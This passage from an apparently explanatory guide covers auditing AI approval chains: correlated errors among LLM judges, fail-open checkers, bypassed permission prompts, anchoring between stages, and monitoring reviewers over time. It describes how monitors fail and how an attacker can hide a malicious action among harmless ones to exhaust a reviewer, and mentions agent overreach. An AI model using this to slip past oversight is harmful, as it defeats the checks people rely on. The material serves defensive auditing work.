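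Specialised reviewers can push the estimate the other way. If one looks mainly for security holes and the other for calculation errors, they will have few findings in common and the formula will overstate the total. The estimate is also unstable when m is only two or three, and an adjudicator must remove false alarms before it is calculated. Since most reviewers share at least some blind spots, the safest assumption is that the true total is higher than the estimate.

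### Judges that share mistakes

Many teams use a panel of LLM judges in the hope that one model will catch what another misses. How much a panel adds depends on how often its members are wrong about the same items. An auditor can measure this on items with known answers by recording a 1 for each wrong verdict and a 0 for each right one, then calculating the correlation between every pair of judges. The effective number of votes is

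k ÷ [1 + (k − 1) × mean correlation]

where k is the number of judges. The formula comes from survey sampling, where the average of k correlated measurements varies as much as the average of this smaller number of independent ones. If the judges' errors are unrelated, k judges are worth k votes. If they always err together, the panel is worth one.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common answer counted as correct. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the panel was worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be worth only about 2.6.

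The nine judges were unanimous on 319 pairs and right on 90.9% of them. On the other pairs, the majority was right 63.1% of the time. Unanimity was informative, but much less so than it would be among independent judges of the same accuracy, who would almost never all be wrong together. Some of the errors may be reasonable readings, because people showed medium or high disagreement on two-thirds of the pairs. But even on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes.

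Choosing models from different companies helped very little. The mean correlation was 0.44 for pairs from the same company and 0.39 for pairs from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

*SynthAVE* (2026) found a larger benefit from mixing families in a test on e-commerce data. It combined 21 judge configurations, some of which used the same model family with different prompts. The mean correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them, and the effective number of votes for the whole panel was about 2.6. The panel still outperformed every individual judge, whereas Kohli's panel did no better than its best member. The effective number of votes therefore measures how redundant a panel is, but not whether it is worth using.

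More capable judges may be more redundant. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) tested a panel of ten judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each, and found it was worth 3.5 independent votes. The paper then compared GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which were each right on 91–93% of pairs in a standard test of picking the better answer. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Adding weaker open models to a panel of six leading ones doubled its worth from 1.9 to 3.8 independent votes. But the three leading models made few errors, even though they tended to make them together, and their majority was still the most accurate, at 93.3% compared with 91.5% for the mixed panel.

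An average correlation can also hide a group of judges that share a weakness. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 20% of the answer key so that judges influenced by the order of the answers were wrong together. The panel's effective number of votes, calculated from the correlations between verdicts, rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the accuracy of the verdicts its judges agreed on most fell to 79%. An auditor therefore needs to see which judges fail together on which items.

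Ten verdicts on one item are not ten separate observations. Hossain and colleagues compared good and bad answers using 100 items and ten judges. They found a statistically significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated the 1,000 votes as independent, and in 52% when they counted each item once.

### A test for false consensus

Some pipelines send an item to a person only when the judges disagree, so they miss any bad item that every judge approves. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) proposes a test for how often that happens. The auditor gives the panel a set of claims known to be false and calculates two numbers.

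*JuryProbe* uses two measures of whether a panel's judges tend to miss the same false claims. The first is the mean correlation between the judges' misses. The second is the false-consensus lift, the rate at which all the judges accept a false claim divided by the rate expected if their misses were independent. For example, if three judges accept 30%, 40% and 50% of false claims, independent misses would lead all three to accept the same false claim 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 6% of the time. If they actually do so 18% of the time, the lift is 3. *JuryProbe* treats a panel as high-risk if the correlation is above 0.15, the lift is above 1.5, and randomly shuffling each judge's misses produces at least as much false consensus less than 5% of the time.

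Zhou and Lin tested three small models that judged short factual claims without looking anything up. They created false claims by altering a number or swapping a name in a true one. Among the false claims that a stronger model could detect, all three judges accepted 15.9% of those with altered numbers, a lift of 3.1, and 3.1% of those with swapped names, a lift of 18. The lift needs to be read alongside the rate, because in another set the lift was 55 even though all three judges accepted only about one false claim in 300.

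When a panel is high-risk, its judges recheck every claim that the majority accepted, this time with a trusted reference text. The table shows the share of false claims accepted in the end.

| | Altered numbers | Swapped names |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote alone | 42.7% | 11.9% |
| References only when judges disagree | 20.1% | 3.5% |
| References for every accepted claim | 0% | 0% |

The middle row contains only false claims that all three judges had accepted. The zeros are a best case because the references were the passages the claims were written from. When a simple search tool supplied the references for scientific claims, false acceptances fell from 21% to about 2%, but acceptance of true claims also fell, from about 60% to 30%.

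A panel that passes the test may still be unsafe. One panel passed when tested on claims that contradicted themselves, but when Zhou and Lin used claims with altered numbers instead, it accepted 42.9% of the false ones. The test has to be repeated whenever the judges or the likely faults change.

### Choosing the second reviewer

A second model is an easy way to find suspicious items, since every disagreement between the models is worth checking. Agreement between them is much weaker evidence. Before an organisation claims that approved items are nearly all good, or relies on a panel to approve actions that can't be undone, it needs to check a random sample of approved items, including those that every model approved, using a person or an outside source of truth. Hossain and colleagues used about 100 trusted labels to estimate how their judges' errors were related, and most teams could collect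 that many.

People seem to be less redundant than models. Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 for the nine models. The human labels were drawn at random from a large pool, so colleagues with the same training might be more redundant.

A human reviewer who sees only what the model saw may miss the same faults. In Mohammadi's tests, for example, the support-desk replies were identical, so a second reader could not have told them apart without a record of the agent's steps. For code, evidence from outside the review might come from a test that runs the program. The Polish audit used the national cancer registry to see which women had later developed cancer.

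Outside evidence helps judges catch only some faults. On the self-contradictory claims, giving the judges a reference for every claim raised the share of false claims they accepted from 1.3% to 13.8%. Checking a claim against the reference did not reveal the contradiction.

### When experts disagree

Sometimes the experts disagree and there is no outside evidence. In the Polish audit, a verdict stood if at least two of the three pathologists gave it. By this rule, they judged 204 of the 374 smears from women with cancer (55%) abnormal, 91 normal and 47 unreadable. They reached no majority on the other 32.

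The pathologists called 55% of these smears abnormal, but they also called 24% of the 830 control smears originally reported as normal abnormal, so the 55% is not a reliable estimate of how many the original screeners wrongly passed. Some of the control smears may have been real misses, but the pathologists also knew what the audit was about and may have been quicker than usual to see a problem. The gap of 31 percentage points between the groups is better evidence of missed warning signs than the 55% alone, and it could not have been measured without controls.

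An auditor in this position should have the experts judge separately before discussion, and report the unresolved items instead of forcing a verdict. Counting all 32 unresolved smears as abnormal would raise the 55% to 63%, so the disagreement matters but doesn't overturn the result. If the range of possible catch rates is so wide that the checker could be either good or useless, the auditor can't estimate a catch rate from the sample.

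It also helps to compare how often the checker disagrees with each expert and how often the experts disagree with one another. If the rates are similar, the checker may simply be facing unclear cases. The experts' reasons will often show that they are applying different rules, for example about whether a request to tidy a folder permits deleting a colleague's files. The organisation should then decide on the rule, write it down, and have everyone judge the items again.

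## Testing the whole approval chain

A checker can do well in every test so far and still protect nothing if nothing acts on its verdict. An auditor of an approval chain should therefore start with the connections between stages, checking that each stage runs on the items it is meant to review and that an item stops when a stage rejects it.

### A gate with no link to its judge

In the food-ordering system that Zhang and colleagues studied, the LLM judge noted a suspected bug in 125 of 220 conversations, but the gate had no link to the judge and failed none of them. The gate failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, returned nothing or broke a fixed rule.

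In an earlier batch of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the agent had not responded. In another 144, the agent responded and the judge noted a problem, but the gate passed all 144. An auditor who saw only the 121 failures in the log could easily have concluded that the gate was enforcing the judge's verdicts.

The judge's scores were misleading too. It could score only three qualities: understanding the customer's intent, keeping to the brand's voice and personalising the service. Of the 125 notes, 114 described problems with the cart or with confirming an order, which fit none of these categories. The judge filed 113 of the 114 under brand voice, so a manager reading the category totals would have seen a problem with tone.

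If the gate had failed every conversation with a note, it would probably have stopped many sound ones. The judge wrote notes on 57% of conversations, but when two people labelled a sample of 80 without seeing the judge's output, one found defects in 15 (19%) and the other in 9 (11%). People miss defects, so some of the extra notes may have been right, but nobody has measured the notes' false-alarm rate.

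The quickest way for an auditor to test a connection is to make the checker reject a harmless item in a test copy of the pipeline and see whether the item stops. If it goes ahead, the checker's accuracy makes no difference. One or two items per connection are usually enough, because the wiring, unlike the checker's judgment, gives the same result each time. The auditor should also watch what the agent does after the rejection, since a block achieves little if the agent can reach the same outcome another way.

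### Missing verdicts

A pipeline also needs a rule for when a checker gives no usable verdict. The pipeline fails open if it treats a missing, late or unreadable verdict as an approval. Programmers often choose this default so that one broken checker doesn't stop all work.

Tanveer (2026) ran into the problem while testing AI reviewers on mathematical answers in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*. One reviewer's provider limited how much text it could process per minute, and 29% of that reviewer's reviews came back empty, all of which the pipeline counted as acceptances. Tanveer noticed the rate of malformed reviews partway through an early run, shortened the reviewers' input and started again. Even then, 16% of that reviewer's reviews were cut off and counted as acceptances.

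Tanveer calls this treatment conservative, which is true in the experiment because it can only make the reviewer look worse at catching errors. In a live pipeline it would be the opposite, because unreviewed answers would go ahead as approved.

If verdicts go missing at random, a fail-open default shrinks both of a checker's rates:

effective catch rate = (1 − share missing) × catch rate

A reviewer that catches 80% of bad items when it responds would catch only 57% if 29% of its verdicts were missing. Its false-alarm rate and discrimination would shrink by the same factor. The catch rate would fall further if the missing verdicts were mostly on long items and long items were more often faulty.

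Treating a missing verdict as a rejection, or failing closed, is safer but can also make a checker useless. *Viva La Vida* (Xu, Zheng and Han, 2026) describes a system built to search for a proof of an open problem about error-correcting codes. All three models on a panel had to approve each proof, and any error counted as a rejection. In 10 of 12 rounds, the verifier based on Claude returned an error or nothing readable, so the panel would have rejected even a correct proof and its discrimination was zero. The system sent no alert, and the record looked the same as a unanimous rejection on the merits.

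The default can also change how accurate a checker appears. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests programs that AI models write to check other agents' work. On one software task, a program by the model Kimi K3 judged nine of 15 cases correctly and timed out on the other six, five of them faulty and one sound. If a timeout counts as an approval, the program is right on 10 of the 15 cases. If it counts as a rejection, the program is right on 14, although it reached a verdict on only nine.

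A log should therefore have a third value for "no verdict", and somebody should watch how often it appears. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) uses an LLM checker that fails open, but it reports this and counts the unreadable verdicts. Giri and Raina describe a similar third outcome in Amazon's Kiro, where the user decides if the LLM reviewer can't.

Auditors can test the default by breaking the checker on purpose. In the test copy, they can cut its network connection, delay its reply past the time limit, garble its output and send it an item too long to process. In each case they record whether the item went ahead and whether anyone received an alert.

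### Sessions that skip the check

Users can also switch a check off. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission prompts, and 62% of users have used that mode or turned off prompts for shell commands. Giri and Raina report that 13.4% of Kiro's interactive command-line sessions started with every tool set as trusted.

Some of these sessions probably run in a sealed-off environment where a bad command can do little damage, but neither company says how many. But a test that plants dangerous commands only where prompts appear leaves out everyone who has turned prompts off. If a check catches 80% of dangerous commands but a quarter of sessions skip it, it stops only 60% of them overall, assuming such commands are equally common in both kinds of session.

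Permission rules have the same effect on a smaller scale. During a week of testing inside Amazon, rules decided about 70% of Kiro's actions, and the LLM reviewed the remaining 30%. The LLM could score perfectly while an overly broad rule let a harmful command through without review. An auditor should therefore count all actions and how many reached each stage.

### How misses combine

Once every stage is running and connected, the chain's error rates depend on how the stages' decisions combine. In many chains any stage can block an item, so a bad item gets through only if every stage misses it. If the stages err independently, their miss rates multiply. Three checkers that each miss 20% of bad items would together miss 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%.

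False alarms add up across an approval chain. If each checker wrongly rejects 3% of good items, a chain of three independent checkers wrongly rejects about 9% of them (1 − 0.97³).

Independence is a strong assumption, because some faults are hard for every checker to detect. In the right-hand column below, each checker still misses 20% of bad items, but half of those misses are faults that no checker can detect. The checkers err independently on the rest.

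| Checkers in the chain | Bad items missed, independent errors | Bad items missed, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

With the blind spot, the third checker lowers the chain's miss rate by only one percentage point, and the chain lets through about twelve times as many bad items as expected from multiplying the checkers' individual miss rates. Adding more checkers with the same blind spot would never bring the chain's miss rate below 10%.

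For two checkers, A and B, the exact formula is

share missed by both = A's miss rate × B's miss rate on the bad items that A approved

B's overall miss rate can replace the last term only if A and B miss items independently. Measuring B on items that have already got past A is safer, because those items are often harder.

In Anthropic's planted-command experiment, the testers and the classifier missed 110 of the same commands. If their errors had been independent, they would have shared about 100 misses. A gap that large would arise by chance in about one in 200 such experiments. Neither saw the other's verdicts, so the overlap came from the commands themselves, not from one checker following the other.

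The gap looks small mainly because the testers caught so little. The classifier missed 116 commands, so at most 116 could have gotten past both. When both checkers are good, shared misses can make a much bigger proportional difference.

Other chains use a later stage to release items. The later stage sees only what an earlier one flagged, and it decides which flags to uphold:

chain's catch rate = first stage's catch rate × share of those catches that the second stage upholds

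The second stage can't catch anything the first stage missed, and it can dismiss real problems the first stage caught. It is useful because it removes false alarms. Claude Code's two-stage classifier does this, but it also misses more overeager actions than its first stage alone.

The damage from a vacuous second stage depends on what that stage is allowed to do. If any stage can block an item, a person who approves everything adds nothing, but items blocked earlier stay blocked. If the person's job is to clear items the first stage flagged, approving everything releases all of them, and the chain's catch rate falls to zero. An auditor with limited time should therefore test the people who clear flags before those who give a second approval.

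### When a checker sees the previous verdict

A later checker can correct fewer errors when it knows what an earlier one decided. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, measured this effect on messages from a system that checks marketing campaigns for prohibited content. An older model had mislabelled 222 of the messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it judged them afresh, but only 11.3% when its instructions included the earlier label and a statement that the item was a revision.

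They also gave the older model, GPT-4.1, wrong labels for 167 messages it had judged correctly on its own, and it switched to the wrong label on 17 of them (10.2%). Telling the model to ignore earlier verdicts cut this to 7 of 163, but telling it to reason step by step did not help. Neither instruction reduced the effect in a separate test with numerical scores, so leaving out the earlier verdict is more reliable.

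GPT-4.1 was released in 2025, and newer judge models may be less easily influenced. The effect also varied by task. When eight models scored texts with a low earlier score attached, seven gave lower scores on average, but the average shift for code review was only about 0.05 points on a five-point scale.

*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-stage chain modelled on ICLR, a machine-learning conference. An AI "area chair" read a paper and its reviews and recommended a decision. An AI "program chair" then received the recommendation, paper and reviews, and made the final decision. The researchers supplied three vague reviews that argued against the conference's real decision and one detailed review that supported it. The final decision followed the vague majority in 48% of cases, and the program chair agreed with the area chair in 933 of 944 cases.

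Under other instructions, the program chair was told to decide independently and to override any recommendation that merely counted votes. It still agreed with the area chair in 891 of 939 cases. The final decision now followed the vague majority in only 28% of cases, but the program chair's few disagreements could account for at most a quarter of that improvement, so most of it must have come from better recommendations by the area chair.

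The program chair may have deferred to the recommendation, but the same model seems to have played both chairs in each run, so the two may have agreed this closely because they judge papers alike. Running the program chair without the recommendation would distinguish between these explanations. Either way, the second stage changed almost nothing, so an organisation could not count it as a second check.

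A later stage can also lose information it needs. In another test by Xie and colleagues, models wrote parliamentary reports from witnesses' evidence in which each key claim came with two stated limits, such as a small sample. Depending on the model, the reports left out both limits for 20% to 65% of the claims they cited. Anyone who approved such a report without access to the original evidence could not have noticed the omissions.

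### Second readers in breast screening

Radiologists have studied deference between people at a much larger scale. In English breast screening, two readers examine each woman's mammograms, and some centres hide the first reader's opinion from the second. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared the two practices across 1.12 million women. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests, the second disagreed 38.6% of the time if blinded and 33.0% if not. Disagreements go to arbitration, so a second reader who defers to the first also keeps the case from reaching an arbitrator.

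The result for approvals was more reassuring. When the first reader had cleared a woman attending her first screen, the second reader recalled her 2.3% of the time, whether or not the second reader could see the first opinion. If seeing an approval made readers less careful, the rate should have been lower when they could see it. Readers here seem to have deferred to decisions to recall but not to decisions to clear.

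Differences between the centres may explain part of this. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blinded, and blinding can't have caused that, because first readers made their decisions before the second reader gave an opinion. Cooper and colleagues cite a Dutch study, without arbitration, in which blinded pairs caught 83% of cancers and unblinded pairs caught 76%.

How much a reader defers may depend on whose opinion it is. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) examined 83,265 Scottish cases in which the second reader could choose to see the first reader's opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves. The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but it had only 11 readers and its data did not show who had looked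 at the first opinion. An auditor of an AI chain might check whether reviewers overrule a well-known model less often than an obscure one when both make the same mistake.

### Relying on somebody else to check

A checker can also do less because another checker exists, which psychologists call social loafing. In the experiments in *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people cross-checked an automated system either alone or with a partner. Those who believed that someone else was monitoring the same system cross-checked it less and missed more of its unexpected failures. The effect shrank when they knew they would receive feedback on their own performance.

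A machine partner can have a similar effect. In a 2023 study described by the British Psychological Society, Dietlind Cymek and colleagues asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. According to Gizmodo, participants found fewer defects when told that a competent robot had already inspected the boards. An engineer who knows that a classifier has screened every command may also catch fewer bad commands, although she isn't a student in a laboratory and the commands run on her own machine.

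Hospital medication checks show that a second check can be carried out without being independent of the first. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses of medicine to 1,523 children. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a later review, reports that nurses carried out more than 90% of the required double-checks, but that only about 1% were fully independent. In most of the others, something the first nurse said or did influenced the second. These checks did not significantly reduce errors compared with a single check. Westbrook and colleagues found that a double-check took 6.4 minutes on average.

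According to a summary by Patient Safety Learning, the same study also found that errors were rarer and less serious when nurses did a double-check that policy did not require. Nurses who choose to ask for a second opinion may be more careful in general, or may ask a more specific question. Because the study only observed what nurses did, it can't separate these explanations from a real benefit of the check.

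A completed double-check may also involve very little checking. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, hospital staff prepared a drug in a simulated ward with planted hazards. They spotted or avoided a median of six of the eight hazards but carried out only one of the seven steps of the double-check. An auditor should therefore record what the second checker looked at, because a signature is not evidence of what was checked.

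Academic publishing recently had a failure of this kind. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites an estimate that about one in twenty papers accepted in 2025 at NeurIPS and USENIX Security, two leading computer-science conferences, contained at least two references that an AI had probably invented. Papers at such conferences normally pass several reviewers and a chair. Looking up a reference takes a minute or two and no special expertise, so the most likely explanation is that nobody was responsible for checking and everyone could assume that the authors or another reviewer had done it. The estimate leaves out papers with invented references that reviewers rejected, so it isn't a miss rate.

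To find such gaps, an auditor can list the faults that matter and ask the people responsible for each stage which ones it checks for. If the classifier's owner says that human reviewers look for leaked passwords, and the reviewers say that the classifier does, the auditor has found a gap without using any test data.

### What each stage adds

The most direct test of a chain is to send known-bad items in at the start and record where each one stops. The auditor should send good twins in with them and block everything at the end, so that no planted item takes effect. These are invented results for 200 items of each kind:

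| Stage | Bad items that reached it | Bad items it stopped | Good items that reached it | Good items it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 200 | 120 | 200 | 4 |
| LLM judge | 80 | 20 | 196 | 6 |
| Human reviewer | 60 | 3 | 190 | 6 |

Two checkers missed 60 of the 200 bad items, and the human reviewer after them let 57 of those through. She rejected 5% of the bad items that reached her and 3% of the good ones, so her approvals here were close to vacuous. She may do better on other faults, since she saw only the bad items that both checkers had missed.

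The table can't show how much the chain depends on each stage, because a later stage might have caught what an earlier one stopped. To find out, the auditor removes one stage at a time and sends the same items through again.

| | Bad items let through | Good items stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Full chain | 57 | 16 |
| Without the classifier | 81 | 13 |
| Without the LLM judge | 75 | 10 |
| Without the human reviewer | 60 | 10 |

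The classifier stopped 120 bad items, but removing it lets through only 24 more, because the judge and the reviewer catch the other 96. The judge stopped 20, and removing it lets through 18 more. Removing either one therefore lets through about as many bad items as removing the other, even though the classifier blocks six times as many. The classifier may still be worth keeping for its speed and low cost.

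Removing the human reviewer lets through three more bad items but prevents six good ones from being rejected. Whether she is worth keeping depends on how harmful it is to miss a bad item. Because the number of misses differs by only three, the auditor should also repeat the test before deciding, particularly since an LLM's verdict can change from one run to the next. People remember items they have seen, so each run needs either new reviewers or a new set of matched items.

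Removing a stage can also change how the remaining people behave. If an engineer has been relying on a colleague to check after her, she may read more carefully once she knows the colleague has gone. A test run without her knowledge measures what the colleague catches. An organisation that plans to drop the stage needs the result of a test she knows about, which also reflects how much relying on the colleague had weakened her own review.

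When every checker judges every item without seeing the others' verdicts, the auditor can calculate from the records what removing one checker would change. Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, did this for breast screening in the Netherlands. The first readers recalled 2,928 women and found 616 cancers. The second readers recalled another 612 women and found 82 more cancers. Without the second readers, the programme would have missed those 82 cancers but spared 530 healthy women a recall. The second readers were far from redundant, although about 13% of their extra recalls led to a cancer, compared with 21% of the first readers' recalls.

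The effect of removing a verifier can also be worked out from the existing record of the proof-search system built by Xu and colleagues. Its Gemini verifier approved three proposed solutions to the open problem that the GPT verifier rejected. With Gemini alone, the system would have announced a solution three times in 12 attempts. No expert judged the three proofs, but the record shows that the second model changed the outcome.

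### Swapping the reviewer

Replacing a stage shows whether a different checker in the same position would do more. Tanveer had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answer 100 olympiad mathematics problems, and it got 52 right. Three other set-ups each added a reviewer, which saw each answer without the solution and either accepted it or rejected it with a critique. After a rejection, the first model had one chance to revise. The reviewers all judged the same 100 answers, so differences between them can't come from luck in the original answers.

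| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected, of 48 | Correct answers rejected, of 52 | Wrong answers repaired | Correct answers spoiled | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | – | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, a weak model | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 52% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another family | 27 | 1 | 12 | 0 | 64% |
| The answering model itself | 41 | 18 | 9 | 3 | 58% |

The weak reviewer could solve almost none of the problems. It accepted 98 of the 100 answers, and its two rejections led to no change, so removing it would halve the cost without affecting the results. It often restated the original reasoning in polished language and declared it correct, so a log of its reviews would look like careful work.

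Self-review caught the most errors (85%), but it also rejected 18 correct answers (35%). The model kept its answer in 15 of those cases despite the critique and switched to a wrong answer in the other three. A model that changed its answers more readily after a critique might have done much worse with the same reviewer, so the small number of new errors isn't evidence that the critiques were good.

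The reviewer from another family, gpt-oss-20b, and the answering model have almost equal discrimination (0.54 and 0.51). Which one is more useful depends on what the pipeline does with a rejection. Here a rejection led to a revision, and gpt-oss-20b, which rejected fewer answers, produced more repairs and no damage. If the pipeline had withheld rejected answers instead, self-review would have released 34 correct answers and 7 wrong ones, while gpt-oss-20b would have released 51 correct and 21 wrong. A team that would much rather give no answer than a wrong one might choose self-review in that case. The comparison is a little unfair to gpt-oss-20b because its 16 cut-off reviews count as acceptances, so some of the 21 wrong answers may be ones it never finished reviewing.

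The gain from 52% to 64% is unlikely to be luck, since all 12 changes were improvements. The difference between 64% and 58% could well be luck, and Tanveer does not claim that one reviewer beats the other on final accuracy. The experiment covers one answering model and only problems with numerical answers. It also never had the model revise the same answers without a critique, so some of the 12 repairs might have come from a second attempt alone. In that case, the reviewer contributed by picking out the answers worth redoing.

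## Tracking a checker over time and repairing it

A test with planted items measures a checker's performance only when it is run. A reviewer may later lose interest, or an update may change the model behind a judge. An organisation that keeps planting items can add up the results as they arrive and raise an alarm when misses become too frequent for a working checker.

### A running score

The usual tool is a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which keeps one score for each checker. The score rises after a miss and falls after a catch, but never drops below zero, so years of good work can't hide a recent decline. Hubig, Lack and Mansmann (2020), in *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care*, apply the method to German hospitals. In the terms used here, their formula for the steps is

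step after a miss = ln(failed checker's miss rate ÷ sound checker's miss rate)

step after a catch = ln(failed checker's catch rate ÷ sound checker's catch rate)

Suppose a sound reviewer catches 80% of planted bad items, and the organisation considers her to have failed if she catches 40%. Her miss rate is 20% when sound and 60% when failed, so a miss adds ln(0.6 ÷ 0.2) = 1.10 and a catch subtracts 0.69. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 4. Here is one possible run of ten items:

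| Item | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Catch | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss | Catch | Miss | Catch | Miss | Miss |
| Score | 0 | 1.10 | 0.41 | 1.51 | 2.61 | 1.92 | 3.02 | 2.33 | 3.43 | 4.53 |

Four misses in a row would also trigger the alarm, since they add up to 4.4. On average, a failed reviewer triggers it after about ten planted bad items, and a sound one triggers it by chance about once every 320 items. A reviewer who has slipped only to 60% takes about 27 items to detect.

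| | One planted bad item per working day | One per week |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to detect a failed reviewer | 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Items she judges in that time, at 100 a day | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Average time between false alarms for a sound reviewer | 15 months | 6 years |

An LLM judge or classifier can check a hundred planted items a day without fatigue, so the same chart would usually show a failure within hours.

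A reviewer who rejects everything never misses a bad item, so her score stays at zero. The auditor therefore needs a second chart for planted good items. If a false-alarm rate of 3% is acceptable and 15% is not, each wrong rejection adds 1.61 to that chart's score and each correct approval subtracts 0.13.

### False alarms across many reviewers

One false alarm in 15 months is tolerable for one reviewer, but a team of twenty, each seeing one planted bad item a day, would have one about every 16 working days even if everyone were doing well. Raising the alarm level from 4 to 7 would make false alarms about twenty times rarer, but it would then take about 18 items to detect a failed reviewer. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a program that uses simulation to find the level that matches the user's acceptable chance of a false alarm, such as 5% a year for a hospital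 with one operation a day.

False alarms add up quickly when many charts run at once. *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system* (Cecil, Bottle and colleagues, 2018) describes charts that track deaths in 122 groups of patients at about 135 English hospital trusts. Each chart has only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm in a year, but more than 16,000 charts together produce up to 17 a year. Over nearly three years, chance alone could account for 49 of 255 alerts. *Non-Restarting CUSUM charts and Control of the False Discovery Rate* (2012) proposes an algorithm that limits the share of alarms that are false, which suits an organisation with hundreds of reviewers.

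An alarm is therefore a reason to investigate, and investigations often find problems. Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*, followed 154 of the English alerts that the regulator pursued. Hospitals found care they could improve after 69% of these alerts, and thought that failings might have affected patients after 25%. Nobody investigated hospitals without alerts for comparison, and those hospitals might also have found care to improve. Half of the investigations found errors in how the hospital had coded its records. An auditor who gets an alarm about a reviewer should likewise check the data first, by confirming that the planted items were really bad and reached the reviewer. The alert letters also went out a median of 15 weeks after the chart crossed its threshold, a delay that removes much of the speed advantage of a running score.

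A team can get results faster by pooling everyone's planted items in one chart. But if one engineer in twenty stops reading, the team's catch rate falls by at most four percentage points, which the pooled chart will probably miss.

### Choosing a response

American laboratories already have rules for responding when someone who reads Pap smears fails a test. Every reader must take a test at least once a year, according to eCFR (2026), the online edition of US federal regulations. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), a reader who fails the first test and scores below 90% on a second, of ten slides, must receive training in the area of failure. The laboratory must re-examine every slide she reads until she scores at least 90% on a test of twenty slides. If she fails that test, she must stop reading slides immediately.

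A similar scale would suit AI approvals:

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The approval rate has risen or review times have fallen, with no planted results | Investigate by starting to plant items |
| The chart has raised one alarm | Investigate by checking the planted items, then giving the reviewer a fresh batch |
| The chart has raised an alarm, and there is a second sign, such as a poor result on the fresh batch or a bad item found after approval | Re-review recent approvals, and have someone else check new ones |
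| The fresh batch shows discrimination near zero, or rejections do not stop anything | Suspend reliance on the checker until it passes a retest |

Changes in the log alone justify only an investigation, because they have too many innocent explanations. The auditor should re-review items going back at least to the last time the score was at zero, since the decline probably began around then. In the example, that means about 1,000 items. If 2% of them were bad, a failed reviewer would have let through about 12 bad items, while a sound one would have let through about 4. With so few to find, it makes sense to start with the approvals that could do the most damage.

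Suspending reliance means nobody counts the checker's approval as evidence of safety. Work can continue if another checker takes over. If a single approval can lead to a database being deleted, the organisation should suspend first and investigate afterwards, because a false alarm causes only a delay.

Some measures can be taken before a reviewer misses any errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum load for each reviewer in advance. When requests exceed it, the system has to slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses planted errors could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that employers may reuse the data on missed errors to judge performance, and that reviewers may then try to improve their scores instead of their reviews.

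### Asking less often

Reducing the number of prompts should help if reviewers have limited attention. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) treats attention as a limited resource and simulates how best to allocate it. Fixed rules and an LLM scored the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent, and every action above a chosen score went to a simulated reviewer. The simulated reviewer caught every dangerous action until it reached its capacity. After that, its catch rate fell by two percentage points with each further review, to a minimum of 20%.

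| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send her | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if she reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Beyond a certain point, sending more actions to the reviewer let more dangerous ones through. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. With 50 harmless actions and a reviewer capacity of 25, a policy that sent 88% of routine actions to the reviewer let the malicious action through 40% of the time. A policy that sent 26% stopped it every time until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions.

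Turan acknowledges that these results follow from an assumed fatigue curve. The simulated reviewer starts out perfect and never recovers, and nobody has fitted the curve to real people approving agent actions. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how much agents can interrupt their users and reports better results than with unlimited questions, but its users were simulated too.

In one experiment, showing people fewer prompts did not make them more careful. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group was asked to approve each action. For the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten to the person. The third group first set their own rules ("allow",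 "ask" or "never") for four kinds of action, such as spending money.

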